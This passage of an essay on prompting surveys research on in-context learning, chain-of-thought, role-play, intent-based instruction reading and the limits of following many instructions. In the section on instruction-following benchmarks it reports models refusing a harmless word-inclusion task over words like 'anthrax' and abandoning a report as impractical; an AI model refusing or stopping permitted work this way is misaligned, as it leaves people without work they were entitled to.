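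Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the reviews with random sentences from elsewhere usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. When the model had to produce the label itself, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16. Most of the benefit disappeared when the examples contained only inputs or only labels. The examples showed the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the text was laid out. The link between a glowing review and the word "positive" must have come from training, and Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell's claim in support. But they don't conclude that examples are unnecessary, since an example is often the least ambiguous way to indicate a task.

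Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, think that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect of random labels. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first, so it can stay the same while the model's confidence in that label falls. Kossen and colleagues instead measured the probability the model gave the correct label. For the largest Llama 2 model, random labels on film reviews lowered it by roughly 40% on a typical item. They also found that random labels do more harm with more examples and larger models. Min and colleagues had used at most 16 examples in most tests and only one model above 20 billion parameters. Their result therefore holds best for small models and short prompts.

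### Examples that teach

Random labels contain no rule to learn. A stricter test is to give the model examples that follow a consistent rule it wouldn't otherwise apply. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google and elsewhere swapped the labels in every example, so that good reviews were always "negative" and bad ones always "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the swap would do far worse than chance. Small models were hardly affected. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the swapped labels most of the time. Large models also did nearly as well with the labels "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to a review's sentiment, as with the ordinary labels.

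Model size doesn't fully explain whether a model learns swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eight examples with swapped labels. The model scored 47.4% on film reviews, so it neither kept to the true labels nor learned the swap. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it covers, including two with under 1.5 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on tasks that depended on understanding a passage.

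Kossen and colleagues tested models on a task that could not have appeared in their training data. The models had to identify which of two of the researchers had written each message in the pair's private correspondence. Nearly all the models did better than chance after enough examples. But when labels were swapped, the same models did not fully overcome the effect of their training. Their accuracy rose well above chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the gap had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full.

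For a familiar task, a few examples mostly select something the model has already learned. For an unfamiliar rule, a capable model can learn something from the prompt that wasn't in its training, though training still affects how easily it does so. A defender of the inference account could reply that the model had already learned to do the usual task with the labels swapped, and to tell two writers apart. This saves the account, but if tasks can combine in this way, there are so many to select from that finding the right one is hard to distinguish from learning it. In any case, selection couldn't produce this shop's 30-day limit, which the model gets only from the prompt.

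Research on the internals of models supports a mixture of recognition and learning. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They found that some heads specialise in recognising the task and others in learning which label goes with which input.

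Liu (2026) argues in *In-Context Fixation* that the inference account is wrong. He gave base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models got at most 12% of the dogs right. He admits that eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat", so he relies more on a second test, in which the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "vex" and "orb". The models put between 42% and 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu thinks a Bayesian learner would have treated the nonsense as uninformative. That seems too quick, because eight examples in which the answer is never a real animal are quite good evidence that the next answer won't be one either.

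### How step-by-step prompting developed

The best-known success of the elicitation view is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It began on social media and blogs in 2020, when users of GPT-3 found that they could guide it through a mathematics problem one step at a time. Reynolds and McDonell looked for prompts that would do this without a person's help. They reasoned that a model which must answer at once has to compute the answer in a single pass through the network, whereas writing out steps lets it store and use intermediate results. GPT-3's training data included many worked solutions, so a prompt only had to indicate that one should come next.

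One of their prompts was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They tried it on a question asking for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, but then answered 27 instead of 81. The prompt had drawn out the form of a worked solution, though the model couldn't yet reliably get one right.

Holtzman and Tan tell the later history. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the method and showed that models did better when the examples in a prompt included written reasoning. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar effect from the sentence "Let's think step by step". Developers later trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length without being asked. The early part of this history supports the elicitation view, since nobody had trained GPT-3 to reason in steps, but o1 and R1 support it less well because they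 owe their skill to further training as well as to whatever ability the sentence had uncovered.

### Prompting as a behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan use this history to argue that prompting should be treated as a science. Language models acquired their abilities through training, not through deliberate design like a program's, so researchers had to discover them afterwards. They compare the situation to meeting an intelligent alien species, where playing a few simple card games with the aliens would reveal a good deal that dissecting them wouldn't. In their account, a good prompting experiment finds reliable behaviour that nobody had reason to expect.

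Thomas McCoy and colleagues' best example concerns shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. After early testers of GPT-4 reported surprising abilities, the researchers varied the tests and found that GPT-4 handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but did much worse with others. A general procedure for shifting letters would work about as well for 12 as for 13. GPT-4's results differed because people on the internet often use 1, 3 and 13. By changing one number in a prompt, the researchers learned something about where the ability came from, without access to the training data or the network's weights.

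The third case, after ciphers and chain of thought, is constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. Developers prompt a model to criticise its own answer against a list of written principles and then revise it. They then fine-tune the original model on the revised answers. Many researchers had doubted that a model could improve by training on its own outputs. The example only partly fits the thesis, because the lasting change comes from fine-tuning, although prompting produced the data for it.

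Much of the paper compares prompting with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal components. Holtzman and Tan borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, what procedure it uses and how its parts carry out that procedure. Prompting is better suited to finding out what a model does, and it works on models of any size that handle language well. Interpretability is better suited to finding out how the parts work. Researchers have used it to recover the exact method by which a small network adds numbers on a clock face, which involves rotations around a circle. Both approaches can help identify the procedure a model uses.

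Liu's experiment with the cats and dogs shows why researchers need both to prompt models and to look inside them. The models gave wrong answers, but when Liu read off the leading answer at each layer of a small Llama model, he found that the correct one was ahead in the middle layers almost every time, and that later layers replaced it with "cat". Prompting alone wouldn't have revealed this, but nobody would have looked for it if a prompt hadn't exposed the failure.

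Holtzman and Tan also answer the complaint that prompting lacks mathematics, replying that plant breeders developed reliable methods long before anyone understood genes. Other critics worry that findings won't carry over to other models, and they respond that some methods, such as few-shot prompting and chain of thought, work across many families of large models. Some critics compare trying many prompts to p-hacking, the practice of running analyses until one gives a publishable result. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model can be tested only in combination with a prompt and a way of choosing tokens, so finding a better prompt reveals something true about that combination. This is right but incomplete, because a researcher who reports the best of 50 prompts still needs to check it on fresh questions, as the users of prompt optimisers do. Holtzman and Tan even regard sensitivity to small changes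 of wording as useful, since it exposes what influences a model.

Holtzman and Tan overstate their case in writing that virtually every major advance in capability began with prompting. InstructGPT's advantage over the much larger GPT-3, for example, came from training on human judgements. They count that training as prompting that developers automated, but by that definition it would be hard to find any advance that wasn't prompting. Their narrower claim, that people often learn what a model can do by trying things in plain language, is much easier to accept.

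### Playing a character

A prompt may select a speaker as well as a task. Reynolds and McDonell point out that GPT-3's predictions cover every way anyone might have continued a text, so the model resembles "a superposition of authors" more than a single person, and a prompt narrows the range. They suggest, for example, that someone who wants thorough, simple explanations and honest corrections should set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. A bare list of those demands might lead GPT-3 to write a comic scene in which the speaker grows more and more exasperated.

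"Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus, turned this idea into a general account. It separates the model, which can continue any kind of text, from the characters that appear in the text it produces. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan, with Reynolds and McDonell, developed a similar account that describes chatbots as playing roles. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object answers every question about that object. A model may not have settled on one, and if the user asks for its final answer several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. In terms of the formula above, the sum runs over characters as well as tasks, and the conversation so far has ruled out only some of them.

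One objection is that all this describes base models, while nearly everyone now uses post-trained models, which follow instructions rather than merely continue documents. A user who wants a sentence translated can ask for it, without imagining a web page on which the translation would come next. The objection is sound in practice, since many of the tricks that GPT-3 needed are now unnecessary. In the Google experiments, post-training on instructions also changed how PaLM models responded to examples. The instruction-trained versions learned "foo" and "bar" labels better than the originals but were worse at following swapped labels, because they relied more on the ordinary meanings of words.

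Defenders of the role-play account can answer that the helpful assistant is one more character, which post-training has made by far the most likely. Some evidence supports this. The post-trained chat models in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments still moved gradually into another persona as examples accumulated. Liu found that instruction-trained models copied a repeated label much as base models do when he gave them plain text without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Adding the markers reduced this copying considerably in one Llama model, though not equally in other model families. The Llama model's weights were the same with and without the markers, so how far it behaved like an assistant depended partly on the prompt.

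But calling the assistant a character doesn't explain where its abilities come from. A model that has practised mathematics through reinforcement learning may solve problems that no author in its training data could have solved, so it can't be imitating any of them. This still fits the broader view that a prompt draws out what training put there, because post-training is training too. But we can't assume that everything a prompt can draw out was already in the documents.

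## The view that prompting is skilled communication

Post-training also changed the kind of reader a prompt has. Someone who wants a translation from a current assistant can explain what the translation is for and which terms to leave in French. On the third view of prompting, a good prompt is a good explanation to a capable reader, and people learn to write one by practice, much as they learn to teach or brief a colleague.

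### Briefing a newcomer

Anthropic's guidance for its current models compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't yet know how the organisation does things. It also suggests testing a prompt by asking a colleague who knows little about the task to follow it, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse Claude.

On this comparison, prompts fail mostly because information is missing. A new employee at the shop would understand "Customers can return goods within 30 days", but she wouldn't know that the till can find a purchase from a bank card, or that the owner hates arguing with regular customers. The owner knows these things so well that she doesn't think to write them down. Teachers have the same trouble, according to *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of prompts. They set assignments that seem clear to them but obscure to their students,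 and advice to be clearer puzzles many of them because they think they already are.

Anthropic's test catches only the gaps that confuse people. A colleague who read the returns rule would probably find nothing wrong with it, since she wouldn't be thinking about gifts either. The owner would learn more by asking her to answer ten real customer messages using only the prompt, then comparing her answers with what the owner would have said.

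A new employee can also ask questions and watch how others work, while a model often has little to go on except the prompt. Anthropic therefore tells developers to ask explicitly for anything they want beyond the basic task. Its example of a weak prompt is "Create an analytics dashboard", and the stronger version also asks for as many relevant features and interactions as possible.

If missing information is the main problem, knowledge of the job should matter more than skill with words. Germani and Spitale (2026) similarly argue in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* that people should mostly give a model knowledge to work on instead of treating it as an authority. A doctor might supply the evidence on a treatment's benefits, risks and uncertainties and ask for an explanation patients can follow. Her expertise helps her choose what to include and notice what the answer leaves out. Someone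 without that expertise can still ask for primary sources and the strongest opposing arguments, but may have trouble telling whether the model has supplied them properly.

### What a reason adds to a rule

An explanation can include reasons, and reasons can settle cases that a rule doesn't mention. Suppose the shop's owner rewrites her policy like this:

> Customers can return goods within 30 days, because after that we can't send stock back to our suppliers. We ask for a receipt so that we know the item came from us and who paid for it.

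Store credit, a request for the aunt's order number and a refusal all fitted the original prompt equally well. The new prompt still doesn't mention gifts, but it favours asking for the order number. The owner wants a receipt because it shows where the lamp came from and who paid, and the order number would show the same. The shop could also use it to find the purchase date, which determines whether the supplier will take the lamp back. A cash refund to the customer looks wrong because her aunt paid. An immediate refusal looks wrong too, because the lamp may well be a recent purchase from the shop.

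The owner could instead have added a rule that gifts go to staff. That would cover this lamp and every other gift, but not a lamp won in the shop's raffle or a receipt too faded to read. A reason applies wherever the same purpose is at stake, including in cases nobody has listed, as long as the reader can work out what would serve that purpose. Python can't do this, and its interpreter skips the comments where programmers write their reasons.

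Explaining a rule can make it easier for customers to talk the assistant out of applying it. A customer on day 33 can argue that the 30-day limit has no point in her case because the shop could resell her kettle that afternoon. The assistant would probably refuse her if it had been given only the rule, but it might agree if it also knew the reason. Some rules exist so that nobody has to argue about each case, and the owner should mark those as firm. Knowing the reasons also doesn't give the assistant any authority. It may correctly conclude that store credit would suit everyone and still have no permission to promise it.

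The argument also assumes that a model uses reasons as a thoughtful employee would. A developer could test this by running the same model with the rule alone and with the rule plus the reasons for it, on cases that neither prompt mentions, and counting how often its replies match the owner's decisions. Research on teaching offers only indirect support. *The Prompt as Practice* cites findings that students are more engaged when assignments have clear instructions and explained purposes, but an engaged student can still get an unfamiliar case wrong.

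### A reader trained to look for intentions

AI companies now try to train models to read prompts in this way. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. Instructions are still usually the clearest signal of what people want. The new version is based on "faithfulness to human intent", which Constantin (2026) sums up in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as grasping what people want rather than following their instructions word for word.

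The Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a purely literal model fails where people most need its abilities, in cases they didn't fully anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it and then leave the decision to her. When a request is unclear, the model should try to satisfy several readings at once or ask the user what she meant.

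If this training works, a prompt is evidence of what its author wants as well as a set of directions. The owner can write less, and a clumsy sentence does less harm. But she can no longer judge a reply only by comparing it with her prompt, because the right reply may depart from her wording. Mistakes also become harder to see. GPT-3 sometimes responded to a misunderstood request with a row of underscores, whereas a model that interprets prompts well but guesses wrongly about the lamp will produce a sensible returns policy that isn't the shop's. This may be why *The Prompt as Practice* suggests that training models to follow instructions made the quality of prompts more important. A model trained this way will attempt almost any request it is allowed to, however incomplete or ambiguous.

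The model also has to determine whose intentions take priority. The owner and the customer with the lamp want different things, and both have written part of the model's input. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The customer therefore can't change the returns policy by saying what she wants it to be. The customer also can't resolve the assistant's uncertainty about the policy, so the advice to ask when in doubt helps only if the owner has given the assistant a way to reach her or her staff.

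OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what to do in a hard case. The Spec asks models to interpret OpenAI's instructions, including the Spec itself, in the same spirit as everyone else's. OpenAI therefore faces the shop owner's problem on a much larger scale, since it has to explain what it wants to a reader who will meet cases OpenAI never considered.

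### Requests, commands and hints

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use a sentence to perform an act, such as promising or ordering. John Searle later classified these "speech acts". One of his classes is the directive, an attempt to get the hearer to do something. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, classify nearly all prompts as directives. A directive has a force, such as that of a command or a request, and a content, which is the action the speaker wants. Speakers can leave either one implicit. "Translate the song" makes both explicit, "I need this song translated" names the action but leaves the force implicit, and "Here's the song" leaves both implicit.

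The central line of the shop's prompt is a directive of this indirect kind. "Customers can return goods within 30 days" looks like a statement of fact, but the owner means it as an instruction to accept some returns and refuse others. A reader who took it only as a fact could repeat it to customers without ever deciding whether to accept a return. In Python, the form of a line determines what it does, so the interpreter can run it without inferring what the programmer was trying to do.

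Šekrst and Karlić compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the two researchers checked every label. The biggest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that name the action to prompts that leave it for the model to infer. Sentence fragments and indirect requests also became more common, while polite phrases became rarer. Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much a model can work out from a hint.

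This is plausible, though the study compares two groups of users and doesn't follow the same people over time. Slightly more of the 2025 prompts came from the middle of a conversation, where a short request is often enough, but that difference could account for at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points. The figures also don't show whether the shorter prompts got good answers. Some of the change may be laziness, which matters less with better models. Hinting also works much better in a chat, where the user can see and correct the reply at once, than in a system prompt that has to work with thousands of strangers. Šekrst and Karlić themselves expect technical users to have started writing more detailed prompts.

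*The Prompt as Practice* describes prompting as something between programming and ordinary writing. The word "prompt" used to mean a teacher's assignment, and also the symbol a computer shows when it is ready for a typed command. A prompt to a language model resembles both in some ways. This is more a description than a testable theory, but it fits the shop's prompt quite well. "Call `can_return` to check the dates" is close to a typed command because it has one correct result, while "Answer politely" is like an assignment because the model has to interpret it.

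### Habits that novices bring

If prompting is communication, people who are good at explaining things to each other should have an advantage. A 2023 study of novices by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues suggests that the habits of human conversation can also mislead them. According to the summary in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the novices wrote prompts much as they would instruct a person, relying on instructions when examples might have worked better. They also generalised from single results, so they made no systematic progress. Bashardoust and colleagues cite other research in which novices greeted the model, thanked it and explained their own thoughts and motives.

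Not all of these habits count against the communication view. Relying on instructions was riskier with the models of that time than with later ones, which have had much more training in following them. The argument for giving reasons also supports explaining one's motives when they bear on the task. For example, it helps to tell the model that a letter is for a landlord who has ignored two earlier requests, but probably not that the user finds letters tedious.

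Generalising from one result is a mistake with any model whose replies vary by chance. People do it naturally because it often works with other people. If a colleague misunderstands a word today, she will probably misunderstand it tomorrow, and she can usually say what she thought it meant. A model given the same prompt ten times may misread it only once. The comparison with a new employee is therefore a better guide to what to put in a prompt than to what to learn from the reply. Liang and colleagues' interviews showed that even professional developers struggle with this.

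### Teaching journalists to prompt

Bashardoust and colleagues tested whether teaching people to prompt helps. In April 2024, 29 journalists in Switzerland used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical study into a social media post of up to 280 characters. They then took a two-hour course and wrote a second post about a different study. The course covered few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, role playing, and how to improve a prompt in stages. One study was about psychiatric hospitalisation and suicide attempts, and the other was about gun violence and suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned which study each journalist received first.

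A professor scored the posts for accuracy without knowing which came after the course. The professor subtracted a point for each factual error or misleading statement and added a point for each sign of depth, such as mentioning a limitation. In addition, 285 members of the public rated the posts on ten qualities, including clarity and engagement.

After the course, the journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, though chance could explain the fall. Some complained that its style was like a secondary school dissertation. None of the ten public ratings changed statistically significantly. Accuracy improved for posts about psychiatric care and got worse for posts about gun violence, but neither change was significant. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the effect of training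 depends on the material's difficulty.

A simpler explanation appears when the same accuracy scores are arranged by group:

| Group | Post before the course | Post after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric care first | −2.31 (psychiatric care) | −1.06 (gun violence) |
| Gun violence first | −0.15 (gun violence) | −1.08 (psychiatric care) |

The group that began with gun violence did better on both topics, by 0.91 points on gun violence and 1.23 on psychiatric care, although it had taken the course before only one of them. If that group happened to have more careful writers, and psychiatric care was the harder topic, we would see these scores even if the course had no effect. Averaging the two groups' changes gives a gain of only 0.16 points.

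Journalists therefore felt more expert after the course, but their work had not measurably improved. The teaching may not explain their gain in confidence, because everyone took the course and some people feel more expert simply after a second attempt. The test was also small, with 29 people each writing one post before the course and one after, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Some participants worked well before any teaching. One went back to ChatGPT six times with clear requests such as "add the publication source", as an editor would with a reporter, while many others pasted in the summary and asked for a tweet.

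### Craft or superstition

Superstitions about prompts are easy to acquire because replies vary. Suppose a prompt gets a good reply 70% of the time, and whenever the reply is bad, the user adds "take a deep breath" and tries again. Even if the phrase does nothing, it will seem to fix seven failures out of ten, because she never sees how often retrying the original prompt would have worked. To find out whether the phrase helps, she would have to run both prompts many times on the same cases and judge the replies without knowing which prompt produced them. If the phrase raised the rate of good replies from 70% to 80%, she would need about 300 runs of each prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

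Few people do this, and *The Prompt as Practice* describes how tips and tricks multiplied in online forums. Some were sound. Step-by-step prompting spread this way before researchers tested it, so a technique isn't a superstition just because it started as a tip. But its users should be able to say what it does and when it will fail. An example is telling a model to "act as a cardiologist". Germani and Spitale report that such roles can change both the framing and the accuracy of an answer, but that the effects vary between models and tasks, and that a role doesn't give the model expertise it lacks. Putting an expert role in every prompt is a ritual, but it becomes a technique when the user has found that it makes a particular model explain heart conditions at the right level for nurses, and has checked that the facts are no worse.

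If prompting is a craft, experienced prompters should also beat beginners on tasks that are new to both, and predict more accurately which prompts will fail. The comparison would have to separate skill at prompting from knowledge of the job. Researchers could give both groups the same full notes on how the shop works, including what it does about gifts, ask each person to write a system prompt for the same model, and score the assistant's replies to customer messages that nobody had seen. If the experienced group still did better, its members would have a skill that the notes didn't supply. If the gap disappeared, most of the skill would lie in knowing what to put in the notes, and the shop's owner would learn more from reading a month of customers' messages than from a course on prompting.

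## Whether a prompt can state everything that matters

The three views of prompting imply different advice for the shop's owner about the customer with the lamp. If a prompt is a program, the owner left out a case and should add it, along with any others she can find. If a prompt draws out what the model learned in training, she needs to state only what the model wouldn't do anyway. If prompting is communication, a capable reader will work out much of what she leaves unsaid. Which advice is best depends on how often models meet unstated requirements and how well they perform when a prompt states everything.

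### Requirements left unsaid

The shop's prompt is underspecified because it leaves out a requirement that matters, how to handle gifts. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of such gaps on three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each task. Some came from prompts that companies and users had published. GPT-4o proposed others, either by listing what could go wrong or by analysing the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept those that at least one reviewer thought important. The requirements included warning travellers about the weather and beginning with a high-level summary.

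Each prompt contained ten consecutive requirements from a job's list of 20 and omitted the rest. The prompts started at different points in the list, so every requirement appeared in half of them. The researchers ran the prompts on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then checked each output against all 20 requirements, including the ten its prompt omitted. They used Python scripts for some checks and language models for the rest. On a sample, the checking models' verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

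In 41.1% of combinations of requirement, prompt and model, the model met the requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. But leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. The 41.1% figure depends heavily on which requirements were tested, and including more formatting rules would have raised it. The 22.6-point drop is better evidence because it compares the same requirements with and without a mention in the prompt.

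Models met unstated format requirements almost perfectly in 70.7% of cases. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, the figure was 22.9%. This fits the view that prompts draw on training. Most users like a summary at the top, so post-training has led models to include one by default, whereas a weather warning matters only for some trips. The shop's missing rule about gifts is conditional too. Conditional requirements are also easy for an author to forget, since most of the examples she tries won't involve them. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' real prompts without being told, so developers use many of their words to ask for things the model would have done anyway.

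Relying on a model's habits is also risky. Across prompts, the rate at which outputs met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. A developer who adds a sentence about tone could therefore change whether her travel assistant mentions visas. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 70B. After an update, the rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim. A developer who liked that habit but had never written it down would have had little reason to check for it after an update.

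### The arithmetic of long prompts

Adding requirements to a prompt can make a model less likely to meet each of them. Yang and colleagues tested prompts with 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other rules about its layout. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt contained all 19.

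A model can follow a high percentage of instructions on average and still rarely produce a response that follows them all. If it follows each instruction independently with probability p, it follows all n with probability pⁿ. At 98% per instruction, it follows all of 10 instructions about 82% of the time, all of 40 about 45%, and all of 80 about 20%. To follow all 40 in nine responses out of ten, it would have to follow each one 99.7% of the time.

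This calculation assumes that p stays the same as the prompt gets longer, and that failing one instruction doesn't make failing another more or less likely. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested both assumptions with up to ten compatible instructions about things like keywords, length and capital letters. When they multiplied success rates measured with each instruction alone, their predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points, but the error fell to 2 points when they used rates measured with all ten instructions present.

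*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) quotes figures for GPT-4o from the same experiment that show why. The model followed 94% of instructions when each was given alone. If it were as reliable with ten instructions at once, and failures were independent, it would follow all ten 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). With ten instructions, however, it followed only 85% of them, which predicts a rate of 20% (0.85¹⁰). It actually followed all ten 21% of the time. So failures were close to independent, but the model followed each instruction less reliably when there were others. In a related test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

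Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found the same near-independence with harder instructions and newer models. The correlation between failures on two instructions averaged 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Most of the exceptions were pairs of instructions that depended on the same feature of the output. In an acrostic, for example, the first letters of the sentences spell a word, so a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both the acrostic and any rule about their number. The correlation between those two was 0.50. When failures cluster like this, perfect responses are more common than multiplying the separate success rates would predict. Perfect responses are less common when instructions conflict, because obeying one makes it harder to obey the other, as when the shop's prompt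 asks for brief replies and also for a full explanation of every refusal.

### How many instructions current models can follow

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included every exact word from a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while some smaller models got much worse after a few dozen. Models were most likely to favour words near the top of the list when it had 150 to 200 words. The task also became strange with the longest lists. Given 500 words to include, the reasoning model o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

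These scores are now out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. Models also failed for reasons other than oversight. Opus 4.7 refused some requests because the list contained words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said that the report wasn't practical.

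Including a word is about the easiest instruction to follow, though, since the word can go anywhere and one mention is enough. Vasileva used 36 kinds of instruction that software can check, including exact word counts, sentences in alphabetical order and a ban on one letter of the alphabet. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 at a time. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven instructions it followed all of them less than half the time. Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. Some of these instructions are puzzles with little practical use, such as writing a palindromic sentence. But Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, reports a score of only 75.9% for GPT-5.5 on IFBench, a test with one or two unfamiliar constraints in each prompt. The leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%. So GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a report and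 still fail about a quarter of the time on an unfamiliar kind of rule.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used a mix of rules closer to a real system prompt. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present. They governed the number of words, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5, and its third column shows what the results would have been if each rule had stayed as reliable as it was in the ten-rule prompt.

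| Rules in the prompt | Essays that followed all of them | Prediction from the rate at ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

The prediction is probably too low, since most of the added rules were of the easier kind, which makes the actual decline more striking. None of the other four models followed all 80 rules more than 2% of the time. Eliav also presented the rules as plain text, as prose, as a table and in Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists), but no format was reliably best. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message increased by 6.6 points the share of rules that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed, and reduced it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A developer could gain a little by testing where to put her rules, but no layout got the models to follow all 80 reliably.

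Kutomanov objects that tests like these can't separate the limits of a model from the difficulty of the task. A short essay has to fit every required word into a fixed length, so each new rule leaves fewer acceptable essays. His own test uses rules that can't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of single-word replacements to make in it. Each replacement has one right answer, however the rest of the text changes.

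On this test GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Competition between rules for the same text therefore doesn't fully explain the decline, at least in this model. The 95% is the accuracy per replacement, so if a text used each of 38 rules once and errors were independent, only about 14% of responses would be flawless.

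The shop's prompt differs from all these tests because most of its rules would apply only to some customers. A model answering a question about a kettle can ignore the rules on gifts and lighting, so 80 rules in a system prompt may be much easier to follow than 80 rules for one essay. But the model has to recognise which rules apply. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on long prompts from real applications in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. According to Kutomanov, these prompts contained 11.9 constraints on average, and the best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of them. Those models are more than a year old, but the result suggests that conditional rules don't make long prompts easy.

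### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of the instructions was a school maths problem about Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

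The researchers took 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and split each one into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, average scores were 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got the same pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, so rewording didn't cause the drop. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations.

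The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Good runs' scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to give a full answer too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then to build on that answer even when new facts contradicted it. The simulated user may exaggerate the problem, since a person who read "three hours" might immediately point out that the snowballs are melting. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because real users wander off the subject and don't always supply all the facts.

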